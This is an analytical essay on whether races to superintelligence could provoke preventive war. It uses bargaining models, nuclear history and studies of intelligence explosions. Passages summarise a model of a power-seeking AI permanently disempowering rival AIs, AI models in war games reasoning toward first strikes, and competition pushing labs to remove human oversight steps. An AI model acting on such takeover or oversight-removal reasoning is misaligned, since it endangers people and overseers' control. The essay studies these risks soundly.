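Simulations with AI models as the players are even harder to interpret. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports that in simulated nuclear crises between a rising and a declining power, the models reasoned in every game that they should act before the balance shifted. But one model reasoned this way while playing the rising power, which does better to wait in the bargaining model. Its explanation cited a line in the scenario saying that the opportunity might not return, so the models may have been following a cue in their instructions.

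Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the United States and China would both be better off if neither built superintelligence. They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps these last two numbers, which does not fit their description.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

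The conclusion depends heavily on the value of 2 for racing alone. If a government thought sole possession of superintelligence was worth more than 10, it would race whatever its rival did. The illustration also leaves out the option of attacking. A laggard that expects to get 0 once its rival pulls ahead would attack if it thought doing so would leave it with more than 0.

### How likely a decisive lead has to be

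So far this section has assumed that the laggard knows a decisive lead is coming. In reality it would have to guess, and people who have thought about the question give very different answers. In his 2025 essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Oscar Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that the only country with superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. He concludes that other countries would be very reluctant to let a rival develop superintelligence unchallenged. In his view, the obstacle is that the leader can't make credible commitments. If it could guarantee that it would share the benefits and leave other countries alone, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

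A reader who had looked into the question gives a much lower figure, below 10%, in a comment on Delaney's essay. The reader, whom the next commenter seems to call Herbie, argues that most of the proposed military uses of superintelligence would not reliably destroy a rival's ability to retaliate, and that governments would be too sceptical of a decisive advantage to attack because of it.

Suppose, in the worked example, that the laggard receives all of this year's prize and that next year the leader gains a decisive, permanent lead with probability q. If that happens, the laggard gets nothing more; otherwise, the two sides remain equals and split the prize. Peace is then worth 5.5 − 4.5q to the laggard, compared with 3.8 from fighting now, so the laggard has reason to attack if q is above about 38%. It would therefore attack if it shared Delaney's view of how likely such a lead is, but not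 if it shared his reader's.

The 38% cut-off assumes that war does the laggard damage worth 12% of the prize. If the damage were worth 30%, the cut-off would be about 78%, and a war with a nuclear power could do much more damage than that.

Delaney's estimate also covers only part of what the laggard would have to believe. Patell and Guest list three things that an adversary of the United States might doubt: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use that advantage to trample other countries. If a laggard gave each of these a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, the chance of all three would be about 34%. It could think each one quite likely and still prefer peace. So the leader might be able to prevent an attack without fully reassuring the laggard, as Patell and Guest argue.

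The third doubt is less reassuring in an ordinary dispute, because a leader that does not want to destroy its rival may still demand better terms once it is stronger, which is all that Fearon's argument requires.

Governments might also fail to recognise the shift while it was happening. Another commenter on Delaney's essay expects even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, whose military uses would emerge slowly and out of sight. Rivals would then react as they did to the spread of computers through the armed forces, with no single moment at which war seemed necessary. A laggard might therefore have a reason to attack without realising it. If it then learned from a sudden demonstration how far behind it was, it would have very little time to decide what to do.

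Experts also disagree about the overall risk. Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, at the high end of the range and Burdette and Demelash at the low end.

### When the United States is the laggard

In most of these arguments, the United States is ahead and China or Russia is considering an attack. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, also considers the reverse in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The United States led by some months when he wrote, but he thought China might still surprise it with a breakthrough. He recommends that American officials rehearse such a crisis to learn when and how they might act against a Chinese AGI project. The options he wants them to examine include diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations and military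 strikes, some of which would be used before China succeeds.

Stokes recommends preparation rather than an attack, and wants planners to consider the risk that strikes would lead to a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, went further and called striking Chinese facilities because of what they might later be used for the height of recklessness. A preventive attack always relies on a forecast of this kind, which may be wrong.

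Other parts of the report weaken the case for striking. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the state that had it would still need to turn it into wealth, power and influence. That could be slow or fail, which would give a laggard time to catch up. Stokes also advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI if China gets there first. Striking makes sense only if the lead would become decisive before theft or American research could close the gap.

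Stokes divides the transition into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. The laggard's motive to strike should be strongest in the second phase, when the danger is near and the leader has not yet gained its advantage. But he warns that the phases may blur together if AGI's arrival is gradual or hard to observe. American planners might then mistake an ordinary advance for their last chance to act, or miss that chance when it comes.

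The report also shows that the motive does not depend on a country's ideology or form of government. An American analyst who imagines his country falling behind considers the same kinds of action that Katzke and Futerman expect from China and Russia. If Chinese leaders take such plans seriously, they may worry about an American attack as they approach AGI, which would give them their own reason to strike first.

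### What states did about nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are probably the best historical comparison, because a rival can often see a lasting rise in power coming and may be able to interrupt it. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. He describes such attacks as relatively rare, though governments seriously considered force several times.

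Some of these attacks, such as the Allied raids on heavy-water production in occupied Norway, took place during wars that had already begun, so they are weak evidence about whether a state would start a war to stop a programme. Threatened states have also often held back. Nine countries have built nuclear weapons since the United States did, and no rival stopped any of them by force. The United States considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

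*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is the main statistical study. It covers all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered doing so. They found that states were more likely to attack or seriously consider it when the two countries had fought before, when the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policy interests diverged. They found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation held states back. Governments were willing to accept serious consequences if they thought that a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them.

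Fuhrmann and Kreps estimate a coefficient of 2.845 for earlier violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.006, which gives a 95% range of roughly 0.9 to 4.8. The effect is very probably real, but it could be modest or very large. Other researchers later reproduced these figures from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but adds no new cases. The study counts seriously considering an attack as the same outcome as carrying one out, so it cannot show what makes a government go from planning to striking.

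These findings fit the bargaining model if we consider what was at stake. The United States did not attack the British or French programmes, although both led to nuclear weapons. It had no dispute with either country large enough to justify a war. A shift in power is dangerous when the two sides have something important to fight over, and the three factors that Fuhrmann and Kreps identify are partly signs that they do.

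Applied to AI, the findings suggest that the United States may be more likely than China to consider a strike if it falls behind. The two countries fought each other in Korea and have many conflicting interests, so the first two factors are present whichever one falls behind. The third, an autocratic rival, is present only if China is about to take the lead. However, this pattern comes from a small number of nuclear cases, which makes it a weak basis for prediction.

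A first nuclear bomb mostly helps a country deter invasion, whereas a decisive lead in AI could let it dictate terms to everyone else. States have sometimes attacked to prevent even the smaller shift in power, so they might be more willing to attack to prevent a decisive one. But the targets in these studies had no nuclear weapons, and the United States and China both have them, so the finding that fear of retaliation did not deter attackers may not apply to these two countries.

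Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a government might accept a danger of nuclear war rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. In 1962 the United States did accept that danger, but it blockaded Cuba instead of attacking the missile sites, and the Soviet Union agreed to take the missiles home. American aircraft could photograph the missiles leaving, but it would be much harder to confirm that a rival had given up an AI system, because the rival could keep a copy.

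## Why a lead that will fade gives the leader a reason to strike

A leader whose advantage will last can wait and then dictate terms, but an AI lead may not last. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, which is one reason they worry less about AI upsetting the nuclear balance. Yet a short-lived advantage is also dangerous, because a leader that expects its rival to catch up is the declining side, and Powell's inequality then applies to it.

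### The leader at its peak

In the worked example, δ is 0.9, the lifetime prize is 10, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 1.2. Suppose now the leader's chance of winning is 0.5 in year 1, 0.8 in year 2, and 0.5 again from year 3 on.

In year 2, a war is worth 8 − 1.2 = 6.8 to the leader. If the leader keeps the peace, it can take that year's whole prize, worth 1. From year 3 the laggard is its equal again and can get 3.8 by fighting, so the leader can have at most the remaining 6.2. The best possible peace is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 6.58 to the leader, which is 0.22 less than a war.

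Powell's test gives the same result. The laggard's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.2 to 0.5, so the left-hand side is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25. This exceeds the threshold of 0.228, so no deal holds and the leader attacks.

The laggard would gladly concede more to avoid this war, which is worth only 0.8 to it. But it has already given up all of year 2's prize, so it can only promise concessions in later years, when it will be strong enough to refuse to make them. The laggard therefore can't make a believable promise when the lead will fade, just as the leader can't when it will last.

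The leader's motive depends on how high the lead peaks and how abruptly it ends. With these costs, the leader has a reason to attack only if its chance of winning peaks above about 0.78. If the laggard took two years to catch up instead of one, and the leader's chance of winning fell to 0.65 in between, the left-hand side of the fuller test would be 0.205 and the threshold 0.217, so a deal would be barely possible. A laggard that steals a copy of the leader's best system may therefore create more danger than one that closes the same gap by slowly imitating it.

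### Why the laggard may attack first

The laggard can see this coming in year 1, while the two sides are still equal. If it fights then, it can expect 3.8. If it waits, it gets at most the whole first-year prize, followed by a war worth 0.8 to it, for a total of 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.72. So it attacks in year 1.

The leader would rather avoid this war, since it would get at least 6.1 by waiting and 3.8 by fighting in year 1. It would willingly promise not to attack at its peak, but the laggard has no reason to believe the promise, because it knows the leader will do better by breaking it. The laggard therefore attacks in year 1, a year before the leader has any motive to fight.

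If the leader's chance of winning had risen to 0.8 and stayed there, a deal would have been possible, with the laggard getting up to 3.88 from peace. So a temporary lead can cause a war that a permanent lead of the same size need not cause. The table compares temporary and permanent leads of different sizes by showing the laggard's payoff if it does not fight in year 1 and receives all of that year's prize. Fighting in year 1 is worth 3.8 to the laggard in every row. Where there is a range, the lower figure assumes that the leader sets the terms from year 2 onwards, and the higher figure assumes that the leader takes only what it could get by fighting.

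| Leader's chance in year 2 | Lead fades in year 3 | Lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4.08 to 4.78 | 2.62 to 4.78 |
| 0.75 | 4.08 to 4.33 | 2.17 to 4.33 |
| 0.80 | 1.72 | 1.72 to 3.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.00 to 2.98 |

A moderate lead is much safer if it is temporary. When the leader's chance of winning a war peaks at 0.75, the laggard does better to wait, even if the leader is as greedy as it can be, because the laggard will soon be strong enough to bargain again. If that lead were permanent, peace would depend on the leader's generosity. But a rise in the peak from 0.75 to 0.80 is enough to make the leader attack, which cuts the laggard's expected payoff from waiting by more than half.

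Patell and Guest associate a temporary lead with a shorter period of reassurance, which is an advantage when the lead is moderate. When the lead is large, the leader still has to keep its promise for a shorter time, but it has more reason to break that promise because it will not get another chance.

A small increase in the losses from fighting would prevent this war. If each side would lose 15% of the prize in a war instead of 12%, the leader would no longer gain by attacking at the peak of its lead. The laggard would then have no attack to fear, and so no reason to fight in year 1.

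### How long the leader can wait

A leader that expects several years of dominance can delay its attack. Suppose its chance of winning will stay at 0.8 for two years before falling back. In the first of those years, the laggard will accept 8% of the prize rather than fight. Keeping the other 92% and attacking the following year is worth 0.92 + 0.9 × 6.8 = 7.04 to the leader, compared with 6.8 for attacking immediately. The danger is therefore greatest near the end of the lead, and several quiet years at the start are little evidence that the leader will stay peaceful.

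In practice, the leader won't know when its lead will end. Suppose the laggard has the same chance of catching up each year, the leader takes the whole prize until that happens, and the two sides split it equally afterwards. The leader then does better to wait if the annual chance is below about 20%, and to attack if it is higher. News that a rival's programme is close to success could therefore prompt a peaceful leader to attack, just as news of an approaching breakthrough can prompt a laggard to.

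Some writers expect the lead to last far longer. An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that the winner of a race to AGI would keep its monopoly almost indefinitely. If so, the leader would have no preventive reason to attack. The essay warns instead that each side will rush an unsafe system into use before its rival can.

A leader that expects to lose its advantage could instead try to stay ahead peacefully, for instance by restricting exports of advanced chips, or threaten to attack unless the laggard stops its AI programme. If the laggard complied and the leader's chance of winning a war stayed at 0.8 for good, the leader could take 92% of the prize every year, worth 9.2 in total, compared with 6.8 from a war. The laggard would be left with 0.8, the same as it could expect from fighting. A leader at its peak should therefore prefer a successful threat to a war,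 as long as it can tell whether the laggard has stopped.

### What a victory has to settle

These results assume that whoever wins a war keeps the prize forever, so the leader attacks to turn a brief advantage into a permanent one.

Suppose instead that the effects of victory last only a certain number of years, after which the two sides are equals again and split the prize. The leader then prefers war to the best possible peace only if those effects last at least 25 years. That is a demanding condition, though it assumes that the laggard will make the largest concessions it can once it has caught up. If the two sides would instead split the prize equally from year 3, the leader attacks when the effects of victory would last at least eight years.

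Eight years is a long time to keep another country from rebuilding an AI programme. A war can destroy data centres and chip factories, but the defeated side's researchers and copies of important software may survive. The leader would probably have to occupy the country, inspect it closely, or use its own AI to move so far ahead that the laggard's recovery no longer mattered. The last option is a form of lock-in. A leader that can achieve lock-in without a war has little reason to start one. If it can't, the laggard may still rebuild after losing the war.

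### Why experts expect the leader to attack

In the three-year example, the laggard strikes first and the leader never gets the chance. Yet Burdette and Demelash consider the leader the likelier attacker. Their framework helps to explain the difference. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, quotes its four variables:

- the characteristics of the expected shift in the balance of power
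- how effective different preventive strategies would be
- how much those strategies would cost
- whether a government thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, which includes the excessive demands that the rival might make once it is stronger.

Powell's inequality compares the shift with the costs. His model leaves out the effectiveness of different strategies because it allows only a war that ends the dispute. It also assumes that the rival's power determines its future demands. Burdette and Demelash argue that the demands a government expects depend on what it believes about its rival, which helps explain why Britain did not fear the American bomb the way the Soviet Union did.

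The passages that Clark quotes put the odds of attack highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect the change to be rapid and the advantage of being first to last. These beliefs could give the leading side a reason to strike, even though they may seem to fit the laggard better because a side with a lasting advantage can wait. The advantage might last only as long as nobody else has AGI, so the leading side, with a great deal to lose, may see a strike as a way to stop a rival from building it.

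Before attacking, a government would have to believe that the shift will be decisive and irreversible, and that enemies set on destroying it will have it at their mercy. It would also have to believe that force can prevent this without causing a general war that would be just as bad. This combination is unusual because a government could easily hold one of these beliefs and doubt the others, which fits Burdette and Demelash's view that war is unlikely.

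The comparison between leader and laggard is a judgement based on three scenarios, because no country has yet had AGI. The study's 2025 working paper compares the chances of preventive war, while another version, titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, compares the chances of preventive attack. Preventive attack is a broader category, since a state might bomb a data centre without starting a war.

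The leader seems more likely to attack than the laggard, even though the laggard strikes first in the example, mainly because the leader knows more. In year 1, the laggard has to act on a forecast. It attacks only if it thinks its rival has more than about a 45% chance of reaching the peak of 0.8, by the same calculation as for an uncertain lasting lead. A laggard that put the chance at 30% would not attack. If the breakthrough then came, the leader would know it was ahead, and the laggard would have missed its opportunity to strike.

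AGI might also help the leader attack more effectively and defend itself better against retaliation, so that striking would do it less harm. A rival without AGI would have to attack with the weapons it already had.

How officials see the technology can matter as much as the technology itself. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises in which participants advised the American government on how to respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought that AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Advice given in an exercise is weak evidence of how often a real government would attack, but it suggests that fear of losing a first-mover advantage may also weaken the checks on a hasty decision.

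Clark concludes from the RAND findings that if governments are more likely to attack when they understand how powerful AI could become, explaining it to them may be dangerous. He thinks future conflict over AI will probably depend mainly on whether national leaders believe in its transformative power. This gives too little weight to the other variables, because a leader who is convinced that AGI will transform the world may still keep the peace if an attack would fail or bring unacceptable losses.

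The advantage may also turn out to be smaller than governments expect. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easy strategic victories, because armed forces constantly adapt to their opponents. AGI would also face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victory difficult in great-power wars. If this is right, the leader's chance of winning may never be high enough to justify an attack, and a laggard that understood this could safely wait to catch up.

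### The American atomic monopoly

The United States had a monopoly of this kind on atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. American officials knew that the monopoly would end but disagreed about when. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior scientific advisers, had warned in 1944 that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. In July 1949, less than two months before the test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest possible one.

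Several prominent people thought the West should use its advantage before it disappeared. In January 1946, Groves wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would not let any country it did not fully trust make atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's ability to make them before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons, under threat of war if necessary. Winston Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, said in October 1948 that the Western powers should bring matters to a head while they alone had the bomb. Russell and Churchill both hoped a threat would be enough, which fits the calculation that a leader gains more from a lasting concession than from a war.

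President Truman did not follow this advice. One reason was that the bomb did not give the United States a decisive lead. The country had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty two years later. In May 1949, a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that a planned atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. American planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe if war came. Even in victory, the United States would have suffered heavy losses and might have settled very little.

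Truman also rejected preventive war on principle. In August 1950, his navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. A few days later Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators and not of free democracies. It is hard to know how much this conviction mattered, because the military case for attacking was weak anyway.

Uncertainty about how long the monopoly would last probably helped keep the peace as well. Someone who agreed with Groves might have put the chance of a Soviet bomb at around 5% each year, which would have made waiting sensible. By the CIA's July 1949 estimate, the chance was closer to 25% a year, slightly above the point at which the leader in the example attacks. Those figures are too rough to apply directly to 1949, but they show how a leader that overestimates how long its lead will last can unintentionally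 miss its best opportunity to attack.

Talk of preventive war continued after the Soviet test. Matthews gave his speech after it, and Powell's example of Eisenhower considering such a war dates from 1953. The United States still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union and better means of delivering them, but it expected this advantage to shrink. The danger from an AI lead would likewise not end with the leader's monopoly, because the leader could remain well ahead after its rival had built AGI and still have a declining advantage to protect.

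The atomic case supports the view that preventive war is unlikely even when a leader expects to lose a monopoly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the leader or the laggard is more likely to attack. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States to prevent the monopoly, but the two countries were allies against Germany while the Americans were building the bomb. And if AGI offered a quick victory with few losses, it would remove the main military obstacle Truman faced.

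### When the leader is an AI system

An AI system acting on its own could also face a fading lead. In a draft paper, the philosophers Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein ask whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future, a question they call the polarity problem. Their answer depends on whether the first power-seeking AI can permanently disempower its rivals before they can defend themselves.

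The basic model uses four lengths of time. Takeoff time is how long an AI takes from its creation to start acting autonomously and become able to attack or defend. Lag time is how far the second AI is behind the first. Attack time and defence time are how long each AI then needs to plan and carry out an attack or a defence.

The first AI can complete its attack after its takeoff time plus its attack time. The second can complete its defence after the lag time, its own takeoff time and its defence time. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, because the model assumes that it is the same for both. The first AI therefore wins if

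**attack time < lag time + defence time.**

Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 15 and the second AI is 20 days behind. Its defence would be ready on day 35, five days too late, so the attack succeeds even though defending is twice as fast. If the second AI were only 10 days behind, its defence would be ready on day 25 and it would survive.

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also show how to work with probabilities. An attack is certain to succeed if either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack. In one example, where the lag lasts months and attacks and defences take days, a single AI has at least a 92% chance of coming to dominate. That figure depends on the probabilities they chose for the example and is not a forecast.

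In the basic model, the first AI attacks automatically as soon as it can. Later versions let the AIs choose between attacking, defending and pursuing other goals by comparing what they expect to gain from each. The second AI can then attack too, but it succeeds only if its attack time plus the lag is shorter than the first AI's defence time. With an attack time of 30 days and a lag of 20, it would succeed only if the first AI needed more than 50 days to defend itself. The second AI would also be undefended while it prepared to attack.

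This makes the leader the natural attacker, whereas in the three-year example the laggard strikes first. The cases differ because the laggard AI can do nothing until it has been through its own takeoff, and by then the first AI may already have attacked. A government that is falling behind in AI already has an army, so it can strike before its rival's breakthrough.

The model also depends on two strong assumptions. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define an attack as permanently disempowering the victim, and they assume that the two AIs cannot avoid conflict by bargaining. In the bargaining model, the leader attacks only if it will lose more from the laggard's recovery than the laggard can compensate it for. If the laggard's defences only keep it safe and give it no power to make demands, the leader may lose very little by letting the laggard complete them.

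Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that humanity would be safer with several superintelligent AIs than with one. If each new AI had a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner would probably not share them, but a large group would probably include some that did. They accept that long conflicts between AIs could harm human bystanders. If several AIs would be safer, shortening the second AI's lag or speeding up its defences would help, because in their model a lead is harmless if it ends before the leader has time to use it.

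## How an intelligence explosion changes the size and speed of the shift

People usually measure a lead in AI in months. The advantage a lead of a given length provides depends on how fast AI is improving, and an intelligence explosion would increase that speed during the race.

### What a four-month lead is worth

If the laggard follows the same path as the leader but g months behind, and AI capability doubles every d months, the leader's AI is always 2^(g/d) times as capable as the laggard's. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) puts the current doubling time at roughly four months. At that pace, the AI of a leader four months ahead stays twice as capable as the laggard's. If capability on both sides began to double every two months, the same lead would make the leader's AI four times as capable.

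In an intelligence explosion, the doubling time keeps shrinking. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, studies the mathematics of such growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a standard equation,

**dA/dt = kAʳ,**

where A is capability, t is time and k is a constant. The exponent r measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, growth accelerates so sharply that A becomes infinite on a particular date, T. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, since the equation will stop fitting reality at some point before T.

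With r at 2, capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), and the laggard has whatever the leader had g months earlier. The ratio between them is therefore

**(T − t + g)/(T − t).**

The table compares the two kinds of growth for a four-month lead, counting a week as a quarter of a month.

| Time left before T | Ratio if capability doubles every four months | Ratio if growth accelerates towards T |
|---|---|---|
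| One year | 2 | 1.3 |
| Six months | 2 | 1.7 |
| Four months | 2 | 2 |
| One month | 2 | 5 |
| One week | 2 | 17 |

A year before T, the lead is worth less in the accelerating race than in the steady one. But the ratio then takes eight months to rise from 1.3 to 2, and less than four more to rise from 2 to 17. A laggard would badly underestimate the danger if it judged by how far behind it had been over the past year.

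These figures depend heavily on r. Setting r to 1.5 squares each number in the last column, so one month before T the lead is worth a factor of 25. With an r of 3, it is worth a factor of about 2.2.

### From capability to a chance of winning

The bargaining model needs the chance of winning a war, but nobody knows how to calculate that from a capability ratio. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that there is no obvious way to convert a percentage score on a test into a percentage chance of victory.

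An invented formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the leader's odds of winning a war are Rᵐ to 1 when its AI is R times as capable as its rival's, where m measures how much AI counts in the fighting. In the earlier worked example, no deal was possible once the leader's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.5 to more than about 0.81, or odds of about 4.2 to 1. If m is 1, a leader with a four-month lead reaches the required capability ratio of 4.2 about five weeks before T. If m is 0.25, because soldiers, factories and geography matter much more than AI, the ratio has to exceed 300, which the leader reaches only in the last few hours before T, long after the equation stops being a sensible guide. There is no direct evidence of which value is closer to the truth, because great powers armed with AI have never fought each other.

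The ratio also depends on the scale. Ord's example is chess ratings, which are the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so progress by chess programs that is steady in ratings is exponential in the basic measure. Similarly, an AI system that makes one mistake in every thousand tasks goes ten times as long between mistakes as one that makes one in every hundred, but its success rate is 99.9% compared with 99%. Whether that is a large military advantage depends on how serious a single mistake would be.

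### The condition for an explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) set out a modern version of the argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that AI would feed back into its own development by enlarging the effective research workforce. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of at least several million of them, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

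Good's conclusion does not follow from automation alone. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what else it needs. Better algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They directly make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable AI, which can do more of the research. Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Progress accelerates without any extra researchers or chips if

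**direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1.**

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4, and the other two are 0.8 and 0.5. The total is 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.8, so progress gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and the 0.5 rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12 and progress speeds up. A company could hand all its research to AI and still see progress slow, if the difficulty of finding good ideas grew faster than AI's ability to find them.

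Chan and colleagues use a related measure, the returns to research effort, which also has to exceed 1. They cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If the figure stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI research would advance ten times faster within about a year and a half. At that pace, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at today's rate. With today's doubling time of four months, that is ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,000. Chan and colleagues warn that these estimates rely on limited data and simplified models.

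### What could slow it down

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Chan and colleagues find mixed evidence on how much this need would slow AI progress. Better software alone probably can't cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it might if small experiments are a good guide to what works at a large scale. Data could also limit progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems can generate attempts and check them quickly, but in biology they may have to wait for slow and expensive laboratory experiments.

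The time each round of improvement takes also limits growth. Ord calls the time for one pass around the feedback loop the generation time. He proves that, however large each improvement is, capability cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks developers are very unlikely to be able to shorten it without limit, so he expects growth to be faster than exponential for a while and then settle at a fast but steady rate.

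The last rows of the table are doubtful because they assume doublings much shorter than a major training run, which can now take three months or more. On the accelerating curve, each doubling takes half the time that remains, so the doublings in the final month take two weeks, then one week, then half a week, and so on. To follow the curve that far, a developer would have to keep improving the same model after its main training, and nobody knows how much progress is possible that way.

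AI may also help with some parts of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show that this can produce a "growth spurt" that then stalls. Suppose two steps in building an AI system each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The computing power needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so overall efficiency almost doubles, but further work on that step can save at most another 0.5 units.

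A rival could easily mistake such a spurt for the start of an explosion. Ord shows that once we allow for more complicated kinds of growth than the standard equation describes, no finite record of past progress can prove that an explosion is coming, so even a rival that had stolen all of the leader's research data would have to guess.

### How close AI research is to an explosion

AI already does much of the work at the leading AI companies. Pistillo and colleagues, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, report that by November 2026 Anthropic's model, Claude, was writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising only at a high level. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each workday of human labour.

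These are the companies' own figures, and they measure how much work AI does, not how much faster progress has become. An estimate from METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, comes closer to measuring the speed-up. As Pistillo and colleagues report it, AI is probably helping Anthropic improve its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic has also announced that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

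A doubled pace counts as an explosion only if it leads to further increases. Cunningham and colleagues try to test this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' results on many tests into a single score. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. This estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, so it could be well off, but they also see signs that the true figure has been rising.

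Chan and colleagues agree that AI research has not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close. They note that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. They also report tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Ord is more doubtful, and said in a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin that self-improvement probably wouldn't set off an intelligence explosion.

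Some of these differences come from definitions. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as any dramatic acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for growth that becomes infinite in a finite time. The looser definition is the relevant one for the risk of war, because a few years' progress in a few months could upset the balance of power even if growth then slowed.

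People still set the overall direction of research and make the most important decisions, which limits how fast research can go. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that wait, they could finish up to five times as fast. Pistillo and colleagues argue that keeping the remaining human steps becomes a greater disadvantage as the rest of the process speeds up, and that competition pushes companies to remove them. A close race may therefore bring an intelligence explosion nearer, because each side risks falling behind if it keeps people involved.

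### From better software to usable military power

The procurement and production delays that sceptics point to would slow weapons much more than software. Developers can use a better AI model for research almost immediately, but new chips require years of construction and manufacturing. Chan and colleagues accept that experiments, specialised materials and regulation could slow down even an AI far more capable than humans.

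The gap may be smallest in cyber operations, where the weapons are software. Chan and colleagues cite cyberspace as a domain where a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and warn that this prospect could push rivals to attack first or threaten to. But defenders could use AI at the same speed, so a cyber lead might not last.

Offence and defence are less balanced in biology. AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to each patient. The leader's advantage could grow fastest wherever an attack depends mainly on design and the defence against it depends mainly on production.

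Progress in AI research might also fail to carry over to other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and show that the narrow ones can accelerate without the broad ones. Likewise, AI that is very good at making other AI more efficient might be little better at planning a military campaign or finding submarines.

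A long delay between a leap in software and the arrival of new weapons gives both sides more time to make concessions, but it could also strengthen the laggard's reason to attack. Suppose the leader's software leaps ahead this year, but its new weapons will take another two years to reach its forces. In the earlier example, the laggard had reason to fight if it thought the chance of a decisive, lasting lead was above about 38%. The leap might raise its estimate of that chance from 20% to 70% while hardly changing its own chance of winning a war. The laggard would then have good evidence that it was about to decline and would still be strong enough to act on it. If the leap gave the leader a decisive cyber weapon at once, the laggard would have no such opportunity.

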